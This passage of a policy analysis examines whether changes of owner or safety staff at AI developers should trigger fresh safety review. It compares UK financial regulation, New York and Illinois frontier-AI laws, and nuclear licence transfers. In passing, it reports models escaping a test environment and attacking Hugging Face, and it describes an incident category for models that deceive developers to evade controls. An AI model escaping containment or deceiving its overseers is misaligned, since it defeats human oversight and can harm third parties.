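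The FCA links this check to the one on owners. It wants Penhallow to apply for the new chief executive's approval when Corran sends its section 178 notice, or shortly afterwards. If Penhallow is not ready to apply, the FCA will probably ask for a draft application. It may oppose the whole purchase if it thinks Corran's candidate is unfit for the role.

Managers sometimes leave without warning, so the rules allow temporary cover. Firms used to have 12 weeks to get a temporary replacement approved. Since 24 April 2026 they have had 12 weeks to submit the application, and the replacement can stay in the job until the regulator decides, according to the National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026). The regulator has three months to decide, so someone could do the job for nearly six months without approval. Most decisions come much faster, and leaving a lender without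 a finance chief would carry its own risks, but a manager can do a lot of damage in six months.

The April changes also extended how long a criminal records check remains valid from three months to six, and removed the requirement for one when people move within the same firm or group. *SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, called this first round of reform "tweaks".

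The regulators proposed larger changes in October 2026, which would extend temporary cover from 12 weeks to 18. The FCA would also stop requiring the absence to be "reasonably unforeseen" and ask only that firms use the cover reasonably, while the PRA would keep the stricter test, as Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) notes.

For some senior roles, banks and larger firms would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment, rather than get its approval first. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists these roles, which include the head of internal audit and the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees. The firm would still vet these people, and the regulator could still hold them to account afterwards. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that the change could let unsuitable people in. Their worry seems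 stronger for these roles than for most, because auditors and risk committees are meant to catch other people's mistakes, and managers who wanted less scrutiny would have a reason to choose weak ones.

The yearly certification of other staff would end. The FCA would rely on existing rules under which firms check a person's honesty and competence on appointment and whenever there is a reason to check again. This would avoid repeating thousands of checks on people whose circumstances have not changed, but somebody would have to notice the reason and act on it. The PRA would still require banks and insurers to take reasonable steps to ensure that people in these roles have integrity.

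Cost is the main argument for the reforms. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the regime covers about 139,000 people and, on the FCA's estimate, costs firms £434.5 million a year. The FCA expects the changes to cut that cost by about 53%, including £133 million from ending certification. These estimates do not measure how much misconduct the checks prevent. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the FCA hopes to introduce the changes in the second half of that year.

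### Approval times and refusals

Decisions on new owners are now fairly quick. The FCA closed 1,221 change-of-control cases in the year to March 2026 and missed the deadline in one (*Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26*). The statutory deadline is 60 working days, or at least 84 calendar days. In the final quarter, half of the cases took 41 calendar days or less, and a quarter took 65 or more. The PRA (2026) closed 69 cases for the firms it supervises in the year to February, all on time, with a median of 30 working days.

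Both regulators aim to decide every change-of-control case by the deadline, while their target for most other types of application is 95%. This is presumably because a change of control is approved automatically if the regulator doesn't respond in time, so a late decision could let in an unsuitable owner.

Approvals of managers have become faster too. The FCA's median approval time for senior managers was 38 days in April to June 2025, according to Financial Institutions News (2025), and roughly three weeks in early 2026. By then it was already deciding 98.1% of these cases within two months, and a planned bill would cut the legal limit from three months to two. Linklaters' *Parliament introduces new bill to reform parts of UK financial services regulation* (2026) lists the deadlines that the bill would shorten, which do not include the 60 working days for vetting new owners. The bill had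 reached committee stage in the House of Commons by late November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

Critics say that the official figures make the regulators look better than they are. Salem and Borley argue in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (2026) that the legal time limit starts only when an application is "complete", so a regulator can gain time by calling it incomplete. They accept that the worst backlogs have gone, but say applicants still wait too long without knowing when a decision will come. Firms made similar complaints to the Treasury, saying that processing takes too long in the UK compared with other countries, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Treasury confirms reforms to FSMA statutory deadlines* (2026).

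The criticism applies more to the measure of punctuality than to the FCA's 41-day median, which runs from the day a notice arrives, complete or not, and so includes time spent chasing missing documents. The PRA's median runs only from a complete application and excludes pauses. Salem and Borley add that the FCA sometimes treats an application as never received because it lacks minimum information, and such cases may not appear in the figures.

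The FCA (2026) replies that it has voluntarily adopted faster targets, and that complete applications are more likely to meet them. It also says that some complex cases will miss their deadlines and that it is right to take longer over them. This is reasonable if the slow cases are the difficult ones, but the FCA blamed its one late change-of-control decision on an operational error.

Refusals are harder to judge. The PRA closed 1,250 senior manager cases in the year to February 2026 and refused none, while firms withdrew 31. Its table of refusals leaves out new owners, and the FCA's quarterly figures count closed cases but don't show how many were approved. The care regulator, by contrast, refused most of the new homecare applications it assessed.

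A refusal rate of zero could mean that the PRA approves almost anyone, that banks do not put forward people who would fail, or that weak candidates withdraw during questioning. We cannot tell from the published numbers which of these explains the rate. If the check works mainly by discouraging bad candidates, moving from approval to notification could weaken it, even though the regulator has hardly ever refused anyone.

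### Validating a credit model after a change

A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to default. Penhallow's might use income, existing debts and payment history, and Penhallow would lend to applicants whose estimated risk is low enough. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published SR 11-7, guidance on managing such models. The agencies told banks to validate a model before using it and again after a material change, and to review each model at least once a year to decide whether the existing validation was still sufficient.

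Under SR 11-7, people who did not build the model should normally validate it, and they need enough expertise to assess it and enough authority to get it changed. They check whether the design is sound, the model keeps working as intended in use, and its forecasts match actual outcomes.

Suppose Penhallow retrains its model on recent loans and adds data from applicants' bank accounts. The validators would ask why the new data should help to predict default. They would then run the model on old loans not used to build it. If it gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default and 70 defaulted, instead of about 40, it would be understating the risk. They would also compare the new model with the previous version and check that the live system feeds it the right data. After launch, Penhallow would keep comparing forecasts with results, but it might take a year or more to learn which new borrowers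 fail to repay.

SR 11-7 left each bank to decide which changes were material. A bank could therefore ignore a corrected label on a form and concentrate on a new scoring method. It could also treat each of ten small adjustments as immaterial, even if together they produced a very different model. Comparing the current version with the last fully validated one would catch this better than comparing it with last month's.

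In April 2026 the federal banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. They intend the new guidance mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the emphasis on validation and monitoring but gives banks more freedom to match the timing and depth of that work to the risk. It does not cover generative AI.

The PRA's equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and also covers their other models, including those used to approve loans. Banks sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and validate the higher tiers more thoroughly. A named senior manager must take overall responsibility for the framework, so the regulator knows whom to question if a bank skips a review.

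Under both the American guidance and SS1/23, the bank decides when to revalidate a model, and its supervisors may examine that decision later. The UK and the EU have a stricter rule for models used to calculate capital: a bank needs its regulator's permission before making a material change. An EU regulation of 2014 set some numerical thresholds for this. For example, a change was material if it cut the risk-weighted value of the loans the model covered by 15% or more. A numerical test is harder to dispute, but it can miss a change that leaves the total unchanged while moving errors from one group of borrowers to another.

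The FCA does not re-test any of these models when it approves a new owner. It reads the buyer's plans and assesses whether the lender will keep meeting its requirements for risk management and internal control, but none of the six statutory criteria requires a test of how well the lender predicts default. This hardly matters on the day after the sale, because Penhallow's model and customers have not changed.

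It matters if Corran then tells Penhallow to lend to people with poorer credit histories, because the unaltered model would have to assess borrowers unlike those it was trained on. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to watch for changes in products and customers that might require a different model. Penhallow is not a bank, so neither the American guidance nor SS1/23 would apply to it, although the FCA's general rules on affordability and risk controls would. The FCA asks for more information when a purchase will bring a material change of strategy or rapid growth. It could then ask Corran when Penhallow will validate its model for the new customers, and make validation by that date a condition of approval.

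## Judging a change of owner at an AI developer

From 1 January 2027, a large AI developer that is sold will have to give New York State an updated list of its main owners. The sale will not require it to reassess its models, and the state will not vet the buyer. The disclosure requirement is in section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois has adopted almost the same rule.

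### What New York requires

The RAISE Act closely follows California's definition of a large frontier developer. The $500 million revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. Section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it files with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

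The statement gives the company's trading names, addresses and main owners, and three people officials can contact. If the company or its ultimate parent is private, it must list everyone who owns 5% or more, directly or through others, or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owner or the reported information materially changes.

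A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a document the Act requires, and up to $3 million for later ones. These larger penalties may also apply to a missing ownership statement.

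The statutory list leaves out safety staff, test results and the buyer's plans, and the section sets no number of days for renewing after a sale. This is a fairly light duty of notification. The main trigger for new safety information in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A change of owner does not trigger this duty if the model stays the same.

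### Four deals under section 1428

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, is private and large enough for the Act to cover it. Another company, Marlow, wants Heron and could acquire it in several ways.

| Deal | Does Larkfield renew its statement? | Does the unchanged model need a new transparency report? |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow buys all of Larkfield's shares | Yes, because the list of owners changes | No |
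| Marlow buys Heron itself | Yes, because the model has a new owner | Probably not |
| Larkfield lists its shares on a stock exchange and Marlow buys 45% | Probably for the listing, but not for Marlow's purchase | No |
| Marlow licenses Heron and hires most of Larkfield's staff | Only if reported details change, such as a named contact | No |

In a share sale Larkfield still owns Heron, so on a plain reading the model has not changed owner. The renewal is due because the list of owners is out of date. New York's rule therefore covers the kind of sale that England's care regulator misses. But the statute requires only the names of people with 5% or more, not the size of their stakes. If an investor already on the list went from 6% to 60%, the list might change only because other names dropped off it. DFS can fix this by asking for percentages on its form, since the statement must contain whatever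 information the office requires.

The sale of the model exposes a bigger gap. The Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. If Marlow has never done so, buying Heron does not obviously make it a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the definition similarly, excluding companies that only use, license or host models that others developed. On this reading, Larkfield would have to renew its statement although it no longer runs Heron, while Marlow, which does run it, might not have to give the state a statement, a safety framework or incident reports.

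Marlow is arguably covered anyway, because the $1,000 penalty applies to "any person" who operates a large frontier model without the required disclosure. But the section requires that disclosure only from large frontier developers, so coverage still depends on the same definition. Marlow might also come under the Act by retraining Heron, though a little fine-tuning may not be enough. Most companies that could afford a frontier model probably train their own and are covered already. The gap would matter if the buyer were an investment fund, or a creditor that took the model after a bankruptcy, and neither would have a record of running a frontier model safely.

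A developer has to tell the state less about its owners once it is publicly traded. Larkfield's statement would no longer have to name a founder with 30% or a fund with 10%, and Marlow could buy 45% without being named either. A British bank regulator would have vetted Marlow at 10%. Federal securities law already requires holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves publicly, which is presumably why New York asks for less. DFS could read those filings, but section 1428 doesn't require it to.

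A sale to a big company can also bring a small developer under the stricter rules for the first time, because the revenue test includes affiliates. If Larkfield earned $200 million last year and Marlow earned $10 billion, the purchase takes Larkfield over the $500 million threshold, although the wording leaves some doubt about whether this happens at once or the following year. Larkfield must then publish a safety framework, follow it, and send DFS regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

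### The Illinois version and New York's rules so far

Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same ownership thresholds, triggers and daily penalty, and also starts on 1 January 2027. The main difference is that developers must renew the statement every year instead of every two years. Illinois also defines a frontier developer by who trained the model, so it probably has the same gap when someone buys the model alone.

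From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, which neither New York nor California requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its framework and given them enough power to do so. If Marlow bought Larkfield and took away the head of safety's authority to stop a release, a competent auditor should find out.

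The audit has two weaknesses as a check on new owners. A sale does not change the audit date, so a company sold just after one audit might not be audited again for nearly a year. The auditor also measures compliance with the Act and with the developer's own framework, so a new owner could weaken the framework and then comply with the weaker version. The owner would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders could at least see what it had done.

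New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that DFS guidance tells large developers to register by 1 January and to send their internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The National Law Review guide repeats the statutory triggers for renewing the ownership statement but mentions no formal regulation requiring an additional safety assessment after a sale.

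Section 1429 lets DFS adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask a newly bought developer to describe any changes to its safety staff, budget and release process. DFS already decides who may buy New York's banks and insurers, so it has staff who know how to vet an owner. But a power to require reports probably does not include a power to block a sale. The federal government may also challenge the whole Act. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the government has told its agencies to contest state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

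### Why merger review does not fill the gap

Competition authorities can stop a sale, but they do so to protect competition, so a buyer that is careless about safety could pass their test if its market share is small. They also have to establish that merger law covers the deal, which usually depends on whether one company gains enough power over another.

Many AI deals fall short of a change of control. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight transactions between AI labs and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all of them lay outside merger law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI through its investment, its supply of computing power and its licence to OpenAI's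 technology, but concluded that this did not amount to control. Vaithyanathan accepts that a broader test would also catch ordinary investments.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, was harder to classify. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three co-founders and most of its staff and licensed its models, but did not buy the company. Lawyers call this an "acquihire". Britain's CMA still treated the deal as a merger, but cleared it. Barlow, Kumayama and colleagues (2025), in *M&A in the AI Era*, explain that the British and German authorities closed their inquiries because Inflection had only a limited presence in the market. The US Federal Trade Commission was still investigating in June 2025. Brazil later ordered a merger review because it considered the deal an ordinary acquisition in substance.

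Merger law can sometimes cover acquihires, but a small market share is little evidence that a safety assessment still holds. After an acquihire, the original developer still owns the model but has lost most of the people who understood it. The hiring company has those people and a licence to the model, but may run it with different safeguards. Both halves of the old assessment therefore need checking. Section 1428 could easily fail to cover such a deal, because ownership of the model and the shares doesn't change.

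National security reviews come closer to a fit and proper test, because they consider who the buyer is. The US government screens some foreign investments in AI companies on this basis. An American company buying another American company does not normally face that review.

### The xAI merger and OpenAI's restructuring

On 2 February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, completed its purchase of xAI, his AI company, which develops the Grok models. AI Central's newsletter *Access Revoked* puts the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq in June, so in about five months Grok's developer went from a separate private company to part of a public one.

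California's SB 53 was already in force, but it requires model reports only for new or substantially modified models, so a merger does not trigger one. If section 1428 had applied, xAI would have had to renew its statement in February because its list of owners had changed. After the June listing, the higher threshold for public companies would have applied to its parent.

We can't infer from this that Grok became more dangerous in February. Musk already led both companies, so the purchase may have changed less than a sale to an outsider would have. xAI has also lost safety staff, but people can leave under any owner. A clearer change came in August, when SpaceX bought Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and put it in the same division as its AI work, with Cursor's engineers working on Grok products. An assessment of Grok written in January could not have accounted for this, and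 a review on the day of the merger might have missed it too, because SpaceX did not announce even a partnership with Cursor until April.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 got much closer scrutiny because a nonprofit controlled the company, and state attorneys general have a duty to protect charitable assets. That reason had little to do with AI. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company, OpenAI Group PBC, in which Microsoft would hold about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have sued to stop it. They agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions.

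Several of the conditions concern safety. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the release meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

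In effect, the attorneys general carried out a limited review of one thing OpenAI's safety assessments rely on. They dealt with who could stop a release and whose interests would count, and did not retest any models. The conditions continue after the transaction, so they can restrain decisions that nobody had planned at the time. How well they work depends on a committee whose deliberations outsiders mostly cannot see. The method does not transfer easily to other developers, because it relies on attorneys general having a charity to protect. They would not have one if Marlow bought Larkfield, which is an ordinary company.

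### Cursor and the supplier that objected

OpenAI judged Cursor's new owner two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, which no safety regulator had done. OpenAI is one of several developers whose models programmers can choose in Cursor. It gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August 2026, that it intended to end its contract with Cursor, and it proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

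OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, citing the record of Musk's companies. It said that Twitter, now called X and part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. Musk had also acknowledged in court that xAI used OpenAI's models to help train Grok, which he described as standard in the industry. PC-Tablet's *OpenAI Cuts Model Access for Coding App Cursor Following SpaceX Acquisition* reports that the Cursor contract expressly allowed cancellation after a change of ownership. If so, that clause worked like the change of control clauses in English care contracts, which let a council object to a buyer whom the regulator never examines.

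OpenAI in effect applied a fit and proper test. It judged Cursor's new owner on past conduct, which is relevant evidence about whether someone will respect safety terms. It did not claim that Cursor had become a worse product or that its staff had misbehaved.

But OpenAI was a poor judge of this buyer, because SpaceX's AI division competes with it and Musk had sued it. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5% and said the two companies were in talks. Programmers would still be able to use OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts or cloud services, so the cutoff would limit SpaceX as a customer more than it would limit use of the models.

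The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that Anthropic, by contrast, responded to the same buyer by promising more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor and calling Cursor a trusted partner. Anthropic has also acted on ownership before, restricting access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. In both cases the supplier that cut access was a direct rival of the actual or rumoured buyer. Suppliers can react faster than any regulator, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they are worried about safety or about helping a competitor.

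### Does a new owner justify a fresh review?

The main reason for a fresh review is that owners decide how much a developer spends on safeguards, how much risk it accepts and when it releases a model. On the day of the sale, however, Marlow has not yet used any of that power. Reviewers could check who can stop a release and whether there is money for Larkfield's nine analysts. Beyond that, they would be assessing Marlow's plans, as the FCA does with the buyer of a lender, and those plans could change. A second review would need to follow some months later, after Marlow has set its first budget and made its first release decision.

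Supporters of review also argue that earlier promises may not bind the buyer. Whether they do depends on the deal. After a share sale, Larkfield is the same legal entity, so its contracts normally continue, although some let the other party leave. If Marlow buys only Heron, it generally takes on Larkfield's contractual promises only if it agrees to. Promises in a published framework are weaker in both cases, because New York law lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Existing owners can do this too, and Anthropic retreated from its commitments on pausing development without being sold. Weak promises are therefore a reason to watch every developer, though a sale makes the problem somewhat worse because the new owner may feel less committed to promises it did not make.

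The most common objection is that the model has not changed, so repeating the twelve laboratory tasks would cost money and reveal nothing new. This is a good argument against a full review but not against a scoped one, because Marlow can weaken the other things Larkfield's report relies on without changing the weights.

Opponents add that the developer's legal duties continue, which is true after a share sale, and the regular summaries to DFS might reveal a problem. Incident reports are less likely to help, because most of New York's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Sacking seven of the nine analysts would make an incident more likely but would not count as one. If Marlow bought only the model, some of the duties might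 not apply to it.

The buyer may also be safer than the seller. A start-up that is running out of money may struggle to protect its weights from theft, and a larger company with a good security team could do it better. Delaying that sale would keep the model at the less secure company, much as slow registration keeps residents with a care provider that wants to leave. This is a strong reason to set a short deadline and to let the buyer improve security before the review ends. It doesn't justify skipping the review, because a buyer with better protections should be able to show them quickly.

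I find the worry about politics harder to answer. A government that can refuse a buyer can also use that power to reward its friends or demand favours unrelated to safety. Only a few companies build frontier models, their owners are well known, and some of them are enemies. OpenAI and SpaceX would each have had an obvious interest in opposing the other's purchases before a regulator. British law limits the same danger in lending with a closed list of grounds for refusal, a deadline and a right to appeal. Those protections would help here, but nobody yet has much experience of judging who is fit to own a frontier model, whereas lending regulators have long experience of judging bank owners. That is a strong reason not to require prior approval for now. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to notify followed by a scoped review, because the reviewer could publish a bad finding but could not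 stop the sale.

### How nuclear regulators vet a new operator

American nuclear regulation is an example of how to vet an operator without re-examining its reactor. Under section 50.80 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, nobody may transfer a reactor's licence without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule also covers indirect transfers, such as when a company takes control of the licence holder by buying its parent.

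The buyer has to provide much the same information about its identity, technical qualifications and finances as a first-time applicant would. The NRC then decides whether the buyer is qualified to hold the licence and whether the transfer is lawful. In practice, it checks whether the buyer will have enough trained staff and can pay to run the plant, and whether there will be money to dismantle it. The law also restricts foreign control of reactor licences, although since 2024 companies from OECD countries and India can qualify if the NRC finds no threat to security or public safety.

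The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not repeat a reactor's safety analysis when the licence is transferred to a new owner. Under section 2.1315 of its regulations, the NRC presumes that a licence amendment which only records the transfer raises no significant hazard. This is sensible because the transfer does not change the reactor vessel or the emergency pumps.

If the new owner wants to do something different with the plant, it needs further permission. In 2022 Holtec took over Palisades, a closed nuclear plant in Michigan, to dismantle it. Holtec later decided to restart the reactor. The NRC's consent to the transfer did not cover a restart, so Holtec had to obtain separate approvals, which the NRC granted in 2025. An AI regulator could treat a buyer's change of plan the same way. Marlow might buy Larkfield to keep Heron on its website, and then need a new review before connecting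 Heron to laboratory equipment.

The comparison is less reassuring about the original assessment. The NRC examined each reactor before licensing it, the licence conditions bind whoever holds the licence, and NRC inspectors work at the operating plants. The NRC therefore has good reason to trust what it already knows about a reactor, and need not re-examine it during a sale. Larkfield, however, assessed Heron itself. If that assessment was weak, a careful check on Marlow would show that the new owner was competent, but nobody would have properly measured the model's risks.

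## Judging a change of managers or safety staff

None of the AI rules described so far requires a developer to redo a safety assessment when its head of safety leaves. A company could replace its whole safety team and keep the same model without having to give anyone a new report. By contrast, an English care home needs its regulator's approval for a new registered manager, as does a British lender for a new chief executive.

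### What an assessment assumes about people

Larkfield's report on Heron relies on people who ran the tests, a head of safety who can stop a release, and staff who keep the safeguards working. All of them could leave without any change to the model's weights.

A model may score low on a test for a dangerous ability because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Good testers try many prompts, give the model useful tools and notice when it nearly succeeds. If Larkfield's testers leave, their finding that Heron helped on three of twelve laboratory tasks remains as reliable as before. But if a new team finds that the next version helps on only two tasks, Larkfield can't tell whether the model has become safer or the testing has become worse.

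The power to stop a release depends partly on who holds it. A long-serving head of safety who talks to the chief executive every week may be able to stop a launch with one email. An acting successor may have the same formal power but be slower to use it, particularly if she hopes to get the permanent job. If Larkfield puts the safety team under its head of research, the person who decides what to do about a bad result will also have a launch date to meet.

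Safeguards fail more slowly. When the filter's engineer moves to another job, Larkfield loses his updates and anything he knew but never wrote down, such as that the filter is weak against requests in certain languages.

| Change at Larkfield | What it can break | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| The senior testers leave | Comparisons between new results and old ones | The new testers repeat a few old tasks on the unchanged model |
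| An acting head of safety takes over | The power to stop a release | Ask the chief executive and the acting head, separately, who can stop the next one |
| Safety merges into research | The independence of the people judging the results | Find out whether a tester can take a bad result past the head of research |
| The filter's engineer changes jobs | The claim that the filter stops 98% of attacks | Run new attacks against it |

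These checks might take days, and none of them repeats the whole assessment. They may also show that the change improved safety. For example, safety staff who work inside a research team can see a model months before its release, when a problem is easier to fix.

### OpenAI in July and August 2026

OpenAI made that argument when it reorganised its safety work. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving. Zeff reported in Wired that the company had just brought its safety and research teams together. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose job grew to cover both research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

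Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke's work had included OpenAI's evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Stan adds that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That week OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6, which the company said showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

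In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, explains that the work passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The reported break-up can't have caused the attack, because the attack came first.

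OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement also quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by 18 August, when Constantin reported the denial.

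Both accounts describe senior people taking one subject each, but they differ over whether the result is still a team. In deciding whether an old assessment holds, that matters less than whether anyone still looks at all of a model's risks together. A model's abilities in hacking and self-improvement might each pose a tolerable risk alone but a much worse one combined. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has it, which may be true, but one manager running several teams is a weaker arrangement than a team with that single job.

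OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to the Financial Times, as cited in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. An unnamed source told the Financial Times that there was "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about whether the company was attentive enough.

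Joshua Achiam announced his departure in the same week as Heidecke. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* had reported earlier that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam, its leader, "chief futurist". Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departures of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Several commercial executives left at about the same time, and one of Axios's unnamed sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. It is unclear whether that source meant the safety staff as well.

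Each of these decisions may have an innocent explanation. Together, they changed who ran safety at OpenAI, whom that person reported to and how the work was divided, all within about two months. The public debate was about whether a team still existed, with little discussion of whether OpenAI's existing assessments were still valid.

### xAI and the idea that safety is everyone's job

Early in 2026, former xAI employees told reporters that the company had little of its safety team left. Elon Musk replied that safety was everyone's job.

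Musk's view is worth considering because a safety department with no power can make a company look careful while changing nothing, and engineers may stop worrying about risks they think are someone else's responsibility. But an assessment relies on particular people doing particular tasks. Even if everyone at Larkfield is responsible for the filter, the company should be able to find out who updated it last week. A company that can answer such questions may not need a separate safety department.

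xAI's written rules gave little help here. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' published frameworks in December 2025, xAI got 50% for risk culture, one of the better marks, and 0% for how it reports risks to senior managers and the board. That fits a company which relies on attitudes more than on assigned duties, although the score covers what xAI had published and not what its staff did. Neither the former employees nor Musk gave outsiders a way to check who was testing Grok or who could have stopped its release.

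### What outsiders could and could not check

Outsiders can usually confirm that a senior person has left, but they learn about reporting lines from leaked memos such as Chen's. Even job titles can be hard to establish. David Robinson left OpenAI later in 2026, and Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes him as leader of the Safety Systems team. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* calls him head of the safety department. In August, OpenAI's spokesperson had called Jain "head of safety".

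Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. His resignation did not make those reports false. But he presumably knew which results the testers had argued about and which doubts were left out of the final text, and his successor may not know this.

Robinson explained his decision in The Atlantic, saying that OpenAI relied on trial and error and that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He is one former employee with a complaint, though he had an unusually good view of the evidence behind the company's safety claims. A company organised as he proposes would also cope better with resignations, since someone else could already do the job.

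Outsiders could not check the things that matter most for the old assessments: how many people worked on preparedness before and after July, whether the tests became less thorough, and whether Jain could stop a release that Glaese wanted. Employees would know, but they have reasons to keep quiet. Kommersant reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers, accusing them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. Whether or not the accusation is true, their colleagues will probably be more careful about talking to outsiders.

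The assessors OpenAI named in November might do better, at least those who are free to talk to employees. They could start with OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, which describes protections such as sandboxing (running a model in a sealed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. For each protection, an assessor could ask who maintains it and talk to that person.

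### What the EU Code asks about people

The EU Code comes closer than the state laws to covering who does what. Under Commitment 8, signatories divide responsibility for systemic risks, the Code's term for the most serious risks. The executives who run research and product development can be responsible for managing the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and should not also run research or product development. The Code also provides for board-level oversight and independent assurance, and for the people responsible to have enough staff, money and computing power.

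OpenAI has signed the Code, but its July reorganisation fits poorly with this division. Glaese runs both research and safety, so she would be a poor choice for the independent executive. This does not show a breach, because OpenAI may have given the role to someone outside her part of the company, and the Code lets signatories adapt the responsibilities to their own structure. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, could ask who holds the role.

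A different part of the Code deals with timing. Under Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must assess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

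- The developer is about to change how it builds models, in a way that could make the risk of at least one of them unacceptable.
- A serious incident or a near miss suggests that the risk is already unacceptable.
- The risk of a model has changed or is likely to, for instance because a safeguard is becoming less effective.

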